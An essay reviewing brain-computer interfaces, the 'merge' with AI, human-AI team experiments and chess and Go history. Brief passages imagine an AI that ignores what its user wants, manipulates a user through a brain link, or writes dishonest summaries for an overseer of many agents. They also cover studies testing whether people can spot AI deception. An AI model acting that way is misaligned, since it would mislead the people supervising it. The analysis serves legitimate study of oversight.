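In *The Merge* (2017), Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that most guesses in Silicon Valley put the merger between 2025 and 2075, and that he believed it had already started. He wrote that phones "control us and tell us what to do when" and that social media feeds determine how people feel. These are odd examples to give in favour of merging, since in both the machine directs the person. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, a critical essay by Torres (2026), quotes the choice Altman went on to describe: people could be "the biological bootloader for digital intelligence" and then fade away, or they could work out what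 a successful merge looks like. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Altman's tone had changed by May 2026, when he wrote that OpenAI wanted to build tools to "augment and elevate people", not entities to replace them.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has long predicted that the Singularity will come in 2045, when he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence by joining it to machines. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a sceptical account of such forecasts, quotes his promise that "we're going to be better at music", as well as funnier and sexier. In 2009 he claimed that by 2024 technology would be able to return him to a biological age of forty, which it has not done. That failed prediction is a reason to treat his other dates with caution, although it concerned ageing rather than brains.

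Altman also co-founded Merge Labs, a research company, in a personal capacity. OpenAI joined its first funding round in January 2026. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) gives the company's mission as "bridging biological and artificial intelligence to maximize human ability, agency, and experience". Merge Labs wants interfaces with much higher bandwidth, which is the amount of information a link can carry per second. OpenAI expects such interfaces to rely on AI that can interpret a user's intent from limited and noisy signals, so an AI would be part of the link.

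Musk's argument about alignment is strongest when the problem is misunderstanding. An AI given a vague instruction has to guess the rest, and it would have to guess less if the person could convey more. But an AI might know exactly what someone wants and still not do it, and a faster link would not help with that. If the link also wrote to the brain, it would give such an AI a new way to influence its user. Musk himself doesn't seem very confident that implants will keep people in charge. 赵's *马斯克最新访谈* recounts an interview with *The Economist* in which he said that AI would probably surpass human intelligence in about five years, and that people were unlikely to be in control in ten.

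### From neurons to a cursor

To fit a Neuralink implant, a surgeon removes a circular piece of skull and a robot sews very fine threads into the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. The threads carry electrodes that pick up electrical signals from nearby neurons. Vance's magazine profile *The Merge*, which shares its title with Altman's essay, follows the first recipient, Noland Arbaugh, who is paralysed from the neck down and had the operation in January 2024. Before the operation, he used a computer by tapping the screen with a stick held in his mouth.

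A chip in the implant compresses the pulses it detects and sends them by Bluetooth to a computer or phone, which at first cannot interpret them. The investment firm Social Capital describes a calibration of about 20 minutes, in which the user imagines movements, such as squeezing a hand, while software learns which patterns of pulses go with each. The software can then turn new patterns into cursor movements dozens of times a second, but it recognises only intended movements, not opinions or plans.

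Researchers usually measure such a cursor by having the user pick out targets in a grid. A common formula for the bit rate is

bit rate = log₂(N − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) ÷ seconds,

where N is the number of targets. Each wrong selection cancels a correct one, so wild guessing earns nothing. With a grid of 900 squares, for illustration, each correct choice is worth about 9.8 bits, and a user would reach 11.32 bits per second by making about 69 more correct choices than wrong ones every minute.

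That figure is the record that Neuralink announced on 1 October 2026. Its engineers had been working mainly on another problem, signal drift. The activity recorded from individual neurons shifts and becomes noisier, so a decoder that worked on Monday makes more mistakes by Friday. Antipov (2026), in *Рекорд мозга. Neuralink заявила*, explains that the company trained a model on more than 50,000 hours of recordings without telling it what the users had been trying to do. The model extracted patterns that stayed stable over time and gave the decoder a steadier signal. Some users then needed about ten minutes of calibration a week instead of ten minutes a day.

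Neuralink says the record is higher than most people without a movement disorder achieve. This is a wonderful result for Arbaugh and others like him, but a much smaller step towards keeping up with computers, because it means the implant has roughly caught up with the hand. In 2024, Musk expected rates of 100 and then 1,000 bits per second, and thought a megabit (a million bits) per second possible in about five years, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Elon Musk*. The record would have to rise nearly 90,000-fold to reach a megabit per second.

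### Decoded speech

Decoding speech from the brain produces words faster than having a person type with a brain-controlled cursor. A speech implant records from areas involved in speaking while the person tries to talk, and software works out the intended words. In 2023 a Stanford team reached 62 words per minute with a patient who had lost intelligible speech to ALS, a disease that destroys the nerves controlling movement. The decoder used a 125,000-word vocabulary and got 23.8% of the words wrong. *让渐冻症患者开口的马斯克，还不是第一名* (江流川, 2026) compares this with Neuralink's result of October 2026, when a patient reached 75 words per minute in the first week after surgery with 5.8% of words wrong. Neuralink had not said whether 75 was a peak or an average, but the error rate was about a quarter of Stanford's three years earlier. A team at the University of California, San Francisco, had already reached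 78 words per minute in 2023.

The best evidence that people can live with such a device comes from UC Davis. A man with ALS used his implant at home for over 3,800 hours across 19 months, producing more than 180,000 sentences. Constantin (2026), in *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy*, reports that he works full time and does not need researchers present to use it. Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of intracortical microelectrode arrays in people with implanted brain–computer interfaces*, found that most of the electrode arrays in 14 people kept detecting intended movements, for up to 7.3 years. That is long enough to be useful to a patient, but someone who merged with AI at thirty would want an implant that lasts longer.

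Some researchers read brain activity without surgery. Meta trained its Brain2Qwerty system on about 22,000 sentences from nine volunteers, who each typed for ten hours while a scanner measured the magnetic fields from their brains. The system recovered sentences that the volunteers were already typing, so the method could help people who can't type but doesn't make a fluent typist any faster.

All these devices give people who can no longer rely on their muscles another way to get information out of the brain. None is yet faster than ordinary conversation, which runs at around 150 words per minute. Healthy people can therefore already communicate faster by speaking than they could through the best implant, and they still can't keep up with a superhuman AI.

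### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses gather about a billion. For example, a very fast typist hits around ten keys a second, and English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. That is equivalent to choosing one of 1,024 possible actions every second.

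Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer" brain, which handles the large volume of sensory input and the details of movement, from an "inner" brain, which works with the few bits needed to control behaviour, one matter at a time. They don't claim to know why the inner brain is so slow. If they are right about its speed, a wider channel between brain and computer would do little to help people keep up with AI, because the inner brain would still limit the flow of information. They recommend language for most patients, since it needs only "interfaces that don't require drilling holes in the user's head".

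Matt Angle of Paradromics, a company that makes a competing implant, replied in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. He largely accepts the finding, but puts the range at 10 to 50 bits per second, with speech at about 40. He calculates that an interface with complete access to someone's thoughts could transmit everything the person wanted to do over a 100-bit-per-second telephone modem from 1959. He also accepts that this undermines stories of transcendence through implants, which assume that people are limited by their input and output, and suggests that our thinking may be what needs replacing.

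Angle defends fast implants on other grounds. An implant has to record in detail even when the message is short, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. People also care about more than the message. Angle imagines a fairground game in which a player throws a basketball at the left hoop when a cat appears on a screen and at the right hoop when a dog appears. Each throw conveys one bit. Someone could play by hearing "It's a cat" and telling a robot "Left", but they would miss nearly all the fun. People who have lost their sight or movement want the experience back, not only the information, and a few spoken commands can't provide that experience.

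A shorter version of the reply, Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential*, goes further and is less convincing. It calculates that describing 14 groups of joints ten times a second, with ten possible positions for each group, takes 465 bits per second, and concludes that a brain limited to 10 bits per second could not manage everyday movement. But Zheng and Meister assign the details of movement to the outer brain. A pianist's fingers take up many positions that the pianist never separately chooses. The 465 bits per second measure how much information it takes to describe a moving body, not how fast a person makes decisions.

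Paradromics' *Think Fast* reports a benchmark result of over 200 bits per second for the company's Connexus implant, about 18 times Neuralink's cursor record, although the two tests are not directly comparable. The result shows that electrodes can carry information much faster than people appear to make decisions, but not that having them implanted lets anyone decide faster.

### Is the channel or the thinking too slow?

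Someone who types with a mouth stick is limited by typing speed, because they know what they want to say long before they can finish spelling it out. In most work that people would want a superhuman AI for, thinking takes longer than communicating the result. A chess player may think for three minutes about a move that takes five bits to specify, since a typical position offers only about 30 legal moves. An implant could save only the second or two it takes to move the piece.

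A person may picture a face or a building quickly and then need hours to draw it, so an interface that captured mental images could save a lot of time. How much it could capture is uncertain, because people tend to overestimate the detail in what they see and imagine. Computers have taken over most of the plotting and calculating that used to fill Licklider's working hours, without a direct link to the brain.

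The difference in speed is easiest to see with a whole team of AI agents. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one person supervises 1,000 agents, each writing 50 tokens a second (a token is a word or a piece of one), and that each token carries 4 bits. Then

1,000 × 50 × 4 = 200,000 bits per second,

which is 20,000 times the person's 10. The person would need five and a half hours to absorb one second of the agents' writing, and about 55 years, without sleep, to absorb a day of it. Musk's megabit link could deliver the whole stream with room to spare, and the reading would still take 55 years. Using Angle's top figure of 50 bits per second brings that down to 11.

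A slow person can in principle stay in charge of very fast machines without reading everything they write, by reading summaries and deciding the main questions. The head of a large company doesn't read every email its staff write, and an order to stop takes only one bit. But with 1,000 agents, another AI would almost certainly choose what goes into the summaries, and the supervisor's control would depend on whether that AI picks out what matters and reports it honestly. Extra bandwidth does little for a supervisor who doesn't know which agents to look at.

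### Building the AI first

If thinking is the bottleneck, an implant would have to improve thinking itself, a difficulty the philosopher Nick Bostrom raised in *Superintelligence* (2014). The eyes already deliver data much faster than anyone can make sense of it, so delivering more would not make a person much cleverer. A device also could not simply send finished ideas into the brain, because each brain encodes what it knows in its own way. The device would have to do some of the understanding itself. A machine that can do that is an AI, and engineers would have to build it before they could connect it to anyone, by which point it could also work on its own.

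This is a serious problem for merging with AI as a safety measure, because it suggests that the protection would arrive after the danger. Vinge expected amplifying people to be the easier route, but events so far support Bostrom's view. Google DeepMind's research agent Aletheia has already produced all the mathematics in a paper, while the best implants are only approaching the speed at which people ordinarily speak or write.

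Merger could still come later, perhaps with superhuman AI designing the interface. OpenAI already expects AI to speed up the neuroscience and engineering that Merge Labs needs. Some writers, including one in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, find it hard to see how people will keep their collective grasp on the world without some fusion with machines, and a late merger might restore that grasp. But people would need good reasons to trust a superhuman AI before letting it design something to go inside their skulls, and if they had those reasons, they would have much less need of merger as a defence.

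### Would the same person come out?

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider questions whether someone who merged with an AI would survive the process. Suppose surgeons gradually replace a person's brain with artificial parts. If being the same person requires the same living brain, the original person dies at some point, even if nobody notices when. Many enthusiasts answer that a person is a pattern of memories and traits, which new hardware could preserve. But a pattern can be copied, and two copies living separate lives can't both be the original person. Merging is also meant to increase intelligence drastically, which would change the pattern. Schneider adds that nobody knows whether artificial parts would support conscious experience.

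These doubts don't apply to an implant that moves a cursor, since Arbaugh is obviously still the same person. They become more serious as the artificial share of the mind grows, and are most serious for mind uploading, which means running a copy of the brain as software. Altman told *The New Yorker* in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded. Torres argues that uploaded people would be a new species, able to share memories at will until the boundaries between individuals dissolved into a "hive mind". That last step needs more argument than Torres gives it, because people who could share memories might choose not to. Still, if merging produces a different person, or no particular person, it has not helped the people who wanted to keep up with AI.

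Schneider's objection is weaker if a person can merge gradually, stop at any stage and go back. People change a great deal between the ages of ten and fifty, and no one concludes that the child has died. A slow merger might be more like growing up than being replaced, but asking the merged mind wouldn't settle the question, because it would remember being the original person either way.

### When the AI does nearly all the thinking

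If a person merged with an AI that handled 20,000 bits for every one the person handled, as in the example of the 1,000 agents, the person's small share would not by itself make the AI a competitor. A ship's pilot decides where the ship goes while supplying almost none of the force that moves it. The AI would still be an extension of the person if the person set the pair's goals, could tell when those goals were not being met, and could break the link. Brin proposed this division of labour, in which the brain does the wanting.

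Unlike the pilot, who can see the harbour, a person in the merged pair would depend on the AI to describe the options and predict their consequences. Choosing among options that somebody else has framed is a weak form of control. Interfaces already frame choices a little. Neuralink has shown a mode in which the cursor jumps straight to the object that the software predicts the user wants. If it jumps to the wrong icon, the user sees the mistake at once. An AI's wrong guess about what its user wanted from a medical treatment or an investment would be harder to catch, particularly if the guess felt like the user's own thought. Angle makes a related point about AI "copilots" for paralysed people, which he thinks reduce their agency when they want to drive their own actions and not be passengers.

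One could test for synergy between a person and an AI by running the AI with and without the person. If the pair did no better than the AI alone, even by the person's own standards, the person would be contributing nothing. The pair might well do worse, because the AI would have to wait for a partner who makes decisions at 10 bits per second. In any contest where speed mattered, merged pairs that kept consulting the human would lose to pairs that had stopped.

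## When does a person working with an AI do better than the AI alone?

Comparing an AI by itself with the same AI plus a person doesn't require an implant. Researchers have made the comparison in more than 150 experiments, usually with the AI giving advice on a screen and the person making the final decision. The outcome depends on a short sum:

team's score = AI's score + errors the person corrects − correct answers the person spoils

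Suppose an AI reads 100 scans and gets 90 right, and a doctor working alone would get 80 right. The doctor would be right on 5 of the 10 scans that the AI gets wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would get 95 right. But the doctor doesn't always know. If the doctor corrects 3 of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules it on 4 scans it had right, the pair gets 89 right, which is 9 more than the doctor alone and 1 fewer than the AI alone.

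*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) calls the share of cases on which only the person is right the "opportunity", and the share on which only the AI is right the "risk". For the doctor these are 5% and 15%. Even always picking the right answer when the two disagree would beat the better partner by only the smaller of these figures, so the pair could get at most five more scans in 100 right than the AI alone.

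As an AI improves, it becomes harder for a person to improve on its answers, because there are fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil. When the AI is right 90% of the time, a doctor who corrects half its errors must spoil fewer than one in 18 of its correct answers to do better than the AI alone. When the AI is right 99% of the time, the same doctor must spoil fewer than about one in 200.

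### The stronger partner

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To qualify, a paper had to be in English, measure the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together, and give enough statistics to compare the three. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified, and they contained 106 experiments and 370 comparisons. Most of the AI systems were simple classifiers that predate today's language models, so the results are best read as evidence about earlier systems.

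Some of these experiments counted correct answers, and others measured error or quality. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. Hedges' g also has a small correction for experiments with few participants. If the standard deviation is 10 points, a g of 0.5 means a difference of five points.

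On average, people working with an AI did better than people alone (augmentation), with a fairly large effect size of 0.64. But the pairs did worse than whichever partner was better alone, with an effect size of -0.23, so there was no synergy. An employer who cared only about the measured score would, on average, have done better to use the stronger partner alone.

The average hides a reversal. Where people were better than the AI, the pair beat both of them, by 0.46 over the better one. Where the AI was better than people, the pair fell short of the AI by 0.54. One research team happened to produce both results with the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AIs:

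| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

With the hotel reviews, people spoiled four more of the AI's answers per 100 than they corrected. Thomas Malone, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, suggests in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that a person who is better at the task is probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This seems a plausible explanation for the reviews, since people who are right 55% of the time on a yes-or-no question do barely better than chance and have little to go on when they disagree with the AI.

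It is still a hypothesis, though, and the experiments allow another explanation. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision. In those systems, the better judge decided only when people were stronger than the AI. This might partly explain the losses, but hardly any of the experiments tried a different arrangement.

The type of task also mattered. When people chose from a fixed set of options, pairs did worse than the better partner alone by 0.27. When people created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, pairs did better by 0.19. That gain could be chance, since it comes from only 34 comparisons, but the difference between the two kinds of task was too large to dismiss. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work combines parts that need human ideas with routine parts, so the partners can divide it. In most decision tasks, both partners made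 the whole decision and then one had to defer to the other.

### The same loss with newer models

The same three researchers have since repeated the analysis for generative AI, which produces text and images, in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). AI agents found and read the papers, and by 26 October 2026 they had extracted 1,955 comparisons from 420 of them. People working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53. They did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35, or by 0.20 without the outlying experiments. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage, so individual numbers may be wrong. But nearly all the studies were new, and they show the same pattern as the old ones.

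Only 54 of the 451 experiments had tested the AI by itself. The rest, almost nine in ten, could show that AI helped people but not whether people working with the AI did better than the AI alone. When a study reports that a new tool improves the work of lawyers or programmers, it is worth checking whether the tool was also tested by itself.

An AI alone can do much better than a person working with it, even when the person gains little from its help. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed cases with or without GPT-4, then a leading language model. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 74% for doctors without GPT-4, 76% for doctors with it and 92% for GPT-4 alone.

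People also sometimes trust AI too much. In another experiment that Margondai and colleagues review, radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy dropped from about 80% to between 20% and 45%, and experience only partly protected them. Telling people to trust AI more would have helped the doctors but hurt the radiologists. Both groups lacked a way to tell which answers to trust.

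### Evidence counted twice

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse correlation neglect, one reason why people use advice badly. It means treating two opinions as independent when both rest on the same evidence. One of their examples is a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor flags 70% of the patients who have it and 1% of those who don't, and so does an AI. A flag from either one means a 6.5% chance of disease. If the doctor and the AI use separate evidence, flags from both raise the chance to 83.1%, so the two together are much more informative than either alone. If both flags rest entirely on the same blood test, the chance is still 6.5%, but a doctor who treats the flags as independent will think it is 83.1%.

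In the general model, the person and the AI each see some of a common pool of equally informative clues about an unknown number. The strength of each is the amount of information in their clues. The overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person knows how strong each source is but adds the two together as if they shared nothing. If p is the strength of what everyone knew beforehand, h the person's strength and a the AI's, the average squared errors are

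person alone: 1 / (p + h)

AI alone: 1 / (p + a)

pair: 1 / T + 2λa / T², where T = p + h + a.

The last term is the penalty for overlap. The pair does better than the person alone when the AI's strength is above (p + h)(2λ − 1). Above another threshold, the AI does better alone than with the person. The table gives both thresholds for p = h = 1, where an AI of strength 1 is exactly as well informed as the person.

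| Share of the AI's clues that the person already has | AI helps the person above | AI does better alone above |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | any strength | 2.56 |
| 50% | any strength | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 70% | 0.80 | 1.06 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A person and an AI can do better together than either would alone only between the two thresholds. This range narrows from both ends as overlap grows, and disappears at 75% overlap. Beyond that point, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone.

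Someone who combined the two sources correctly would never do worse than either. Amin and colleagues therefore conclude that the AI alone will eventually do better than the pair if AI keeps improving and people's use of it does not. But if the person and the AI share no clues, the upper threshold disappears and the pair stays slightly ahead of the AI however strong it becomes. A person working with a superhuman AI could still contribute by knowing something that the AI has no access to, such as how a patient looked and moved during the consultation. New sensors and records might give the AI those clues as well. Amin and colleagues leave measuring the overlap in clues in real jobs to later research, so the table doesn't show which side of a threshold any profession is on.

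Their model also assumes that the person knows how good the AI is, which is often false when models change every few months. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) drops this assumption. It considers a forecaster who can ask an AI for unlimited predictions but seldom learns whether they came true, such as a scientist asking which experiments will work. The forecaster is sure only that the AI's predictions have at least some connection with the truth.

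If the AI tends to guess low when the forecaster guesses high, adjusting a little towards the AI's prediction will reduce the forecaster's average error, even though they don't know how good the AI is. If the two tend to err in the same direction, the adjustment could make things worse. The forecaster can then count on a gain only if the AI's minimum accuracy is high enough, and their own predictions poor enough, to outweigh the shared errors. Byun and Wilder regard relying on the AI in that situation as a step towards automation, because the reason for relying on it is that the person predicts poorly.

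They then used OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini to check which situation people are in. Human and AI errors were positively correlated in both data sets. The correlation was 0.96 on a public set of forecasting questions, where 1 would mean that the errors rose and fell exactly together, and 0.22 on predictions of social-science experiment results. Prompts that told the AI to correct human errors or argue against the obvious view seldom removed the positive correlation. In one case, a contrarian prompt made the correlation negative for the social-science predictions, and combining the human and AI forecasts then cut the error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone.

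### Choosing whom to believe

If people are bad at knowing when to trust an AI, perhaps software could decide for them. In May 2026, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, with 1,886 questions that included science problems, long texts and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. More than 420 people without special expertise answered the questions, as did GPT-5-mini. The software compared how confident the people and the AI were, then picked an answer. The researchers left out one set of questions that was too easy for the AI and tested the software on 952 of the rest.

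People alone got 49.9% right, the AI 68.9% and the combination 69.3%. The gain of 0.4 percentage points is about four questions, and the study was much too small to distinguish that from luck. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of questions, so the combination could have gained much more. The software missed most of that gain because the AI was often just as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the deception questions, its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right.

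GPT-5-mini is a small model, and experts might have beaten it on questions where these participants could not. Shi and colleagues followed up with 3,957 questions related to AI safety, choosing tasks that the AI found hard, which brought the two sides' scores much closer. Committees of three people got 62.5% right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet got 65.3%. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of the questions (the opportunity), and only Claude was right on 15.5% (the risk), so choosing the correct answer whenever either side had it would have scored 78.0%. The team tried 260 ways of setting up the choice between human and AI answers. Even when they picked the rule that did best on the test questions for each setup, the combined answers scored an average of 0.3 points below the better partner.

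In these tests, a chooser who always picked the better answer would have gained more from pairing an AI with a human committee than from pairing it with another company's AI, because the two AIs shared more mistakes than the AI and the committee did.

AI assistance made that second opinion less independent. In one method, an AI split each question into parts, filled in the parts it was confident about and left the rest to the person. With this help the committees' accuracy rose from 62.5% to 64.5%, which a study of augmentation would have reported as a modest success. But on the questions that the AI got wrong when working alone, human accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. The help had moved people's answers closer to the AI's, including its wrong ones. The way Shi and colleagues assigned the conditions can't prove cause and effect, but Xu and colleagues had found something similar. Showing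 people the AI's top two answers helped them considerably when the AI was right and had no clear effect when it was wrong.

Splitting up the work can also leave out the main question. When Xu and colleagues asked whether an AI was being deceptive in a conversation that involved gardening advice, the software produced a list of subtasks about gardening. Nobody asked about deception, and the teams scored zero on all three sets of deception questions.

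### Feedback and better teamwork

Some researchers think the experiments are unfair to people. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamines the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants came for one session, had no practice and judged about 30 cases without learning which answers were correct. They are unlikely to have worked out when to trust the AI. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the correct answers.

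Pairs with feedback did slightly better than the stronger partner, by 0.12, and pairs without it did slightly worse, by 0.17, although neither figure is clearly different from zero. When the AI explained its answers, pairs with feedback did better by 0.30 and pairs without it did worse by 0.31. An explanation can make a wrong answer sound convincing, and people need to see that some of those answers are wrong before they learn to be careful. However, none of the papers varied feedback deliberately, so the studies that offered it may have differed in other ways.

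Feedback could help a person learn which of the AI's errors they can catch, which would create synergy. Or it might only teach them to defer to the AI, which would keep the pair from doing worse than the AI alone but could never make it do better. In three studies with detailed enough data, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when the task gave them useful signals, which looks more like learning to defer. Feedback also requires that someone eventually finds out the right answer.

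*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports synergy with language models. People working with OpenAI's GPT-4o outperformed GPT-4o alone, and people did much better with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, than without it. The large gap in performance between the two models narrowed considerably when each worked with people. The paper treats as a separate question whether these benefits come from real teamwork or from users adopting correct answers that the AI supplies. Both models are well behind the best systems of late 2026, and the earlier evidence suggests that synergy is easiest to find when the AI is not too strong.

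Teams could also divide the work so that each partner handles what it does better. Only three experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis assigned the parts in advance. Their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to support a conclusion, but the 2026 update also found better results where people and AI had separate subtasks. Malone argues that organisations need to redesign the whole process rather than just hand out pieces of the existing one. For scientific work, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends establishing who is more competent at each task, who has information the other lacks, and when each should form a judgement before hearing the other's. Asking people first would at least keep their errors independent of the AI's, which is what makes their judgements useful. Shi and colleagues suggest testing this, as well as showing people the AI's evidence but not its verdict.

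These proposals are easy to try, but they all depend on the person having something to add. If an AI eventually becomes better at every part of a task and has all the person's information, redesigning the process would mean leaving the person out.

### What accuracy leaves out

A lower score can be a better result. If the three errors the doctor corrected in the opening example were missed tumours, and the four correct answers the doctor changed led to unnecessary follow-up scans, most patients would prefer the pair's 89 correct answers to the AI's 90. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about rare mistakes with very serious consequences. This is a good reason to weight errors by the harm they do, but not yet to keep the doctor, because engineers might be able to make the AI more cautious about tumours too.

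*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) lists other things the comparison misses. A person and an AI who both perform very poorly can achieve synergy by doing slightly better together. An overall gain can conceal worse results for some groups of patients, and the gain may be too small to justify the hours people spend on it. Researchers can also measure synergy only after they know the correct answers, so a doctor can't use the measure to decide whom to believe about a current patient. Ferrario and colleagues would treat a record of past synergy as one of several pieces of evidence about whether to accept a team's decisions.

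They also mention accountability. Many institutions want a person to answer for a decision about medical treatment or a prison sentence, even if an AI would decide more accurately. A person can explain the decision to those it affects, and can lose a job over it. But accountability is worth much less if the person can't tell the AI's good answers from its bad ones, because an official who approves whatever the AI recommends can be blamed for a mistake they had no real chance of preventing. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Green of 41 government policies that required human oversight of algorithms. Green concluded that people mostly could not provide the oversight required, and that the policies could create a false sense of security.

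The most lasting reason to involve people may be that somebody has to say what they want. Margondai and colleagues distinguish this from checking whether an answer is correct, and nearly all the experiments test only the checking. Even when the AI worked alone in these studies, researchers had chosen the question and set the standard for answering it. A patient might sensibly leave the diagnosis to an AI and still decide whether a few more months of life are worth a drug's side effects. The patient doesn't make the AI more accurate, but it would be a mistake to let the AI make that decision without asking, because no scan shows how much someone would mind losing their sense of taste.

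## What happened to people's role where AI caught up with the best of them?

Experiments on human-AI teams usually last one session and use an AI that does not change. A few fields have a longer public record, in which machines improved until the best people could no longer beat them. This happened in chess around the turn of the century and in Go in 2016, and it is happening now in mathematics, forecasting and AI research. These records show whether people kept choosing the problems, doing the work and understanding the results, and whether their own skills improved.

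### Chess players with computers

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. The next year Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, and both could consult a chess program during the games. They drew 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. In a 2010 essay, *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov wrote that he thought the programs had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Six games prove little, and since no computer played alone, the match could not show whether either man played better with his program than the program would have played by itself.

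Freestyle tournaments, which let teams use any computers they liked, came closer to testing that. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won one in 2005 with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov concluded that a good way of working with the machine could matter more than the strength of the player or the machine. One tournament is weak evidence because luck can decide it, though optimists about AI have repeated the story ever since.

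In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances by freestyle teams at eight events between 2005 and 2008 with 849 by computers playing alone in the same years. He evaluated them all with Stockfish 4, a stronger program from 2013. If teams and computers had played equally well, each would have filled about half the top places in every ranking. When Regan ranked the performances by how often the moves matched Stockfish's choice, teams took 85 of the top 100 places. When he ranked them by how much the average move worsened the position, according to Stockfish's evaluation, teams took slightly less than half.

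Both results can be true. Suppose a team matches Stockfish on 70 moves in 100 and loses 0.2 of a pawn on each of the others, while a computer matches it on 60 and loses 0.15 of a pawn on each of the others. Each loses the equivalent of six pawns in total. Regan's figures would fit teams that found the best move more often but lost more when they missed it. Many teams also consulted several programs at once, and Regan did not compare them with the same programs running without people, so some of the teams' advantage may have come from having more than one program.

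In "centaur" chess, a person and a computer play as a team. According to the economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *“Centaur chess” is now run by computers* (2024), the person's job had mostly been to choose which program to trust when the programs disagreed, usually without adding any chess judgement. That stopped being useful once the programs became strong enough. Later, programs that worked on very different principles made the choice worthwhile again, but by then software could make it. A team that included the Google DeepMind researcher Tom Zahavy combined up to ten versions of the chess program AlphaZero, each trained for a different strategy, and the combination played better than AlphaZero alone.

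### The argument over correspondence chess

People may have kept a useful role for longer in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and the International Correspondence Chess Federation allows them to use computers. In an interview in *Talking modern correspondence chess* (Nastasio, 2018), Wolff Morrow, a former United States correspondence champion, said that a player could get a fairly decent rating by copying a powerful engine (a chess-playing program) but could not reach the top that way. Morrow was still analysing on a computer he had owned since 2008.

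Morrow's method was laborious. He listed the possible moves by type of piece, played out the engine's plans to see where they led, and made it examine moves that neither his analysis nor the engine's had covered. Sometimes he chose a move that the engine did not rate highest. He also searched an opponent's old games for favourite openings that nobody had properly tested. This gave him information that an engine analysing only the position on the board would not have.

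Jon Edwards, a world correspondence champion, thought his contribution was planning. He described spending 38 moves of one game manoeuvring his opponent into advancing a pawn one square, a plan he believed no computer would consider. An engine searches an enormous number of continuations but can miss a benefit that is too far ahead. Edwards still couldn't find a win in that game.

Readers of Morrow's interview were unimpressed. One pointed out that Anson Williams, among the best centaur players, had been rated about 1600 at ordinary chess, the level of a decent club player. Another thought the real skill was data science. These comments are a good argument that chess ability mattered little, but people could still be contributing something else, as the two amateurs of 2005 apparently did.

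Morrow himself expected this contribution to end. Draws were becoming more common as players worked out which openings were safe, and he predicted that within 25 years a cautious player with a good database and the strongest engine would effectively play perfect chess. He was also sure that AlphaZero would not beat him in a correspondence game. He may well have been right, but an engine playing without him might also have drawn against AlphaZero. Correspondence events match people with engines against other people with engines, so their results can't settle whether the person adds anything. A better test would also enter the same engine, on the same hardware, with nobody directing it.

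### What players learned from the programs

Most chess and Go players compete without a computer, so the main question for them is whether superhuman programs have made them better. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the greatest Go players. In the second game, its play on move 37 was so unlike normal human play that "Move 37" became shorthand for an original idea from a machine.

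In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. They used a superhuman program to compare the chance of winning after each player's move with the chance after the program's preferred move. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also made more moves that were new to the records, and these moves became associated with better play.

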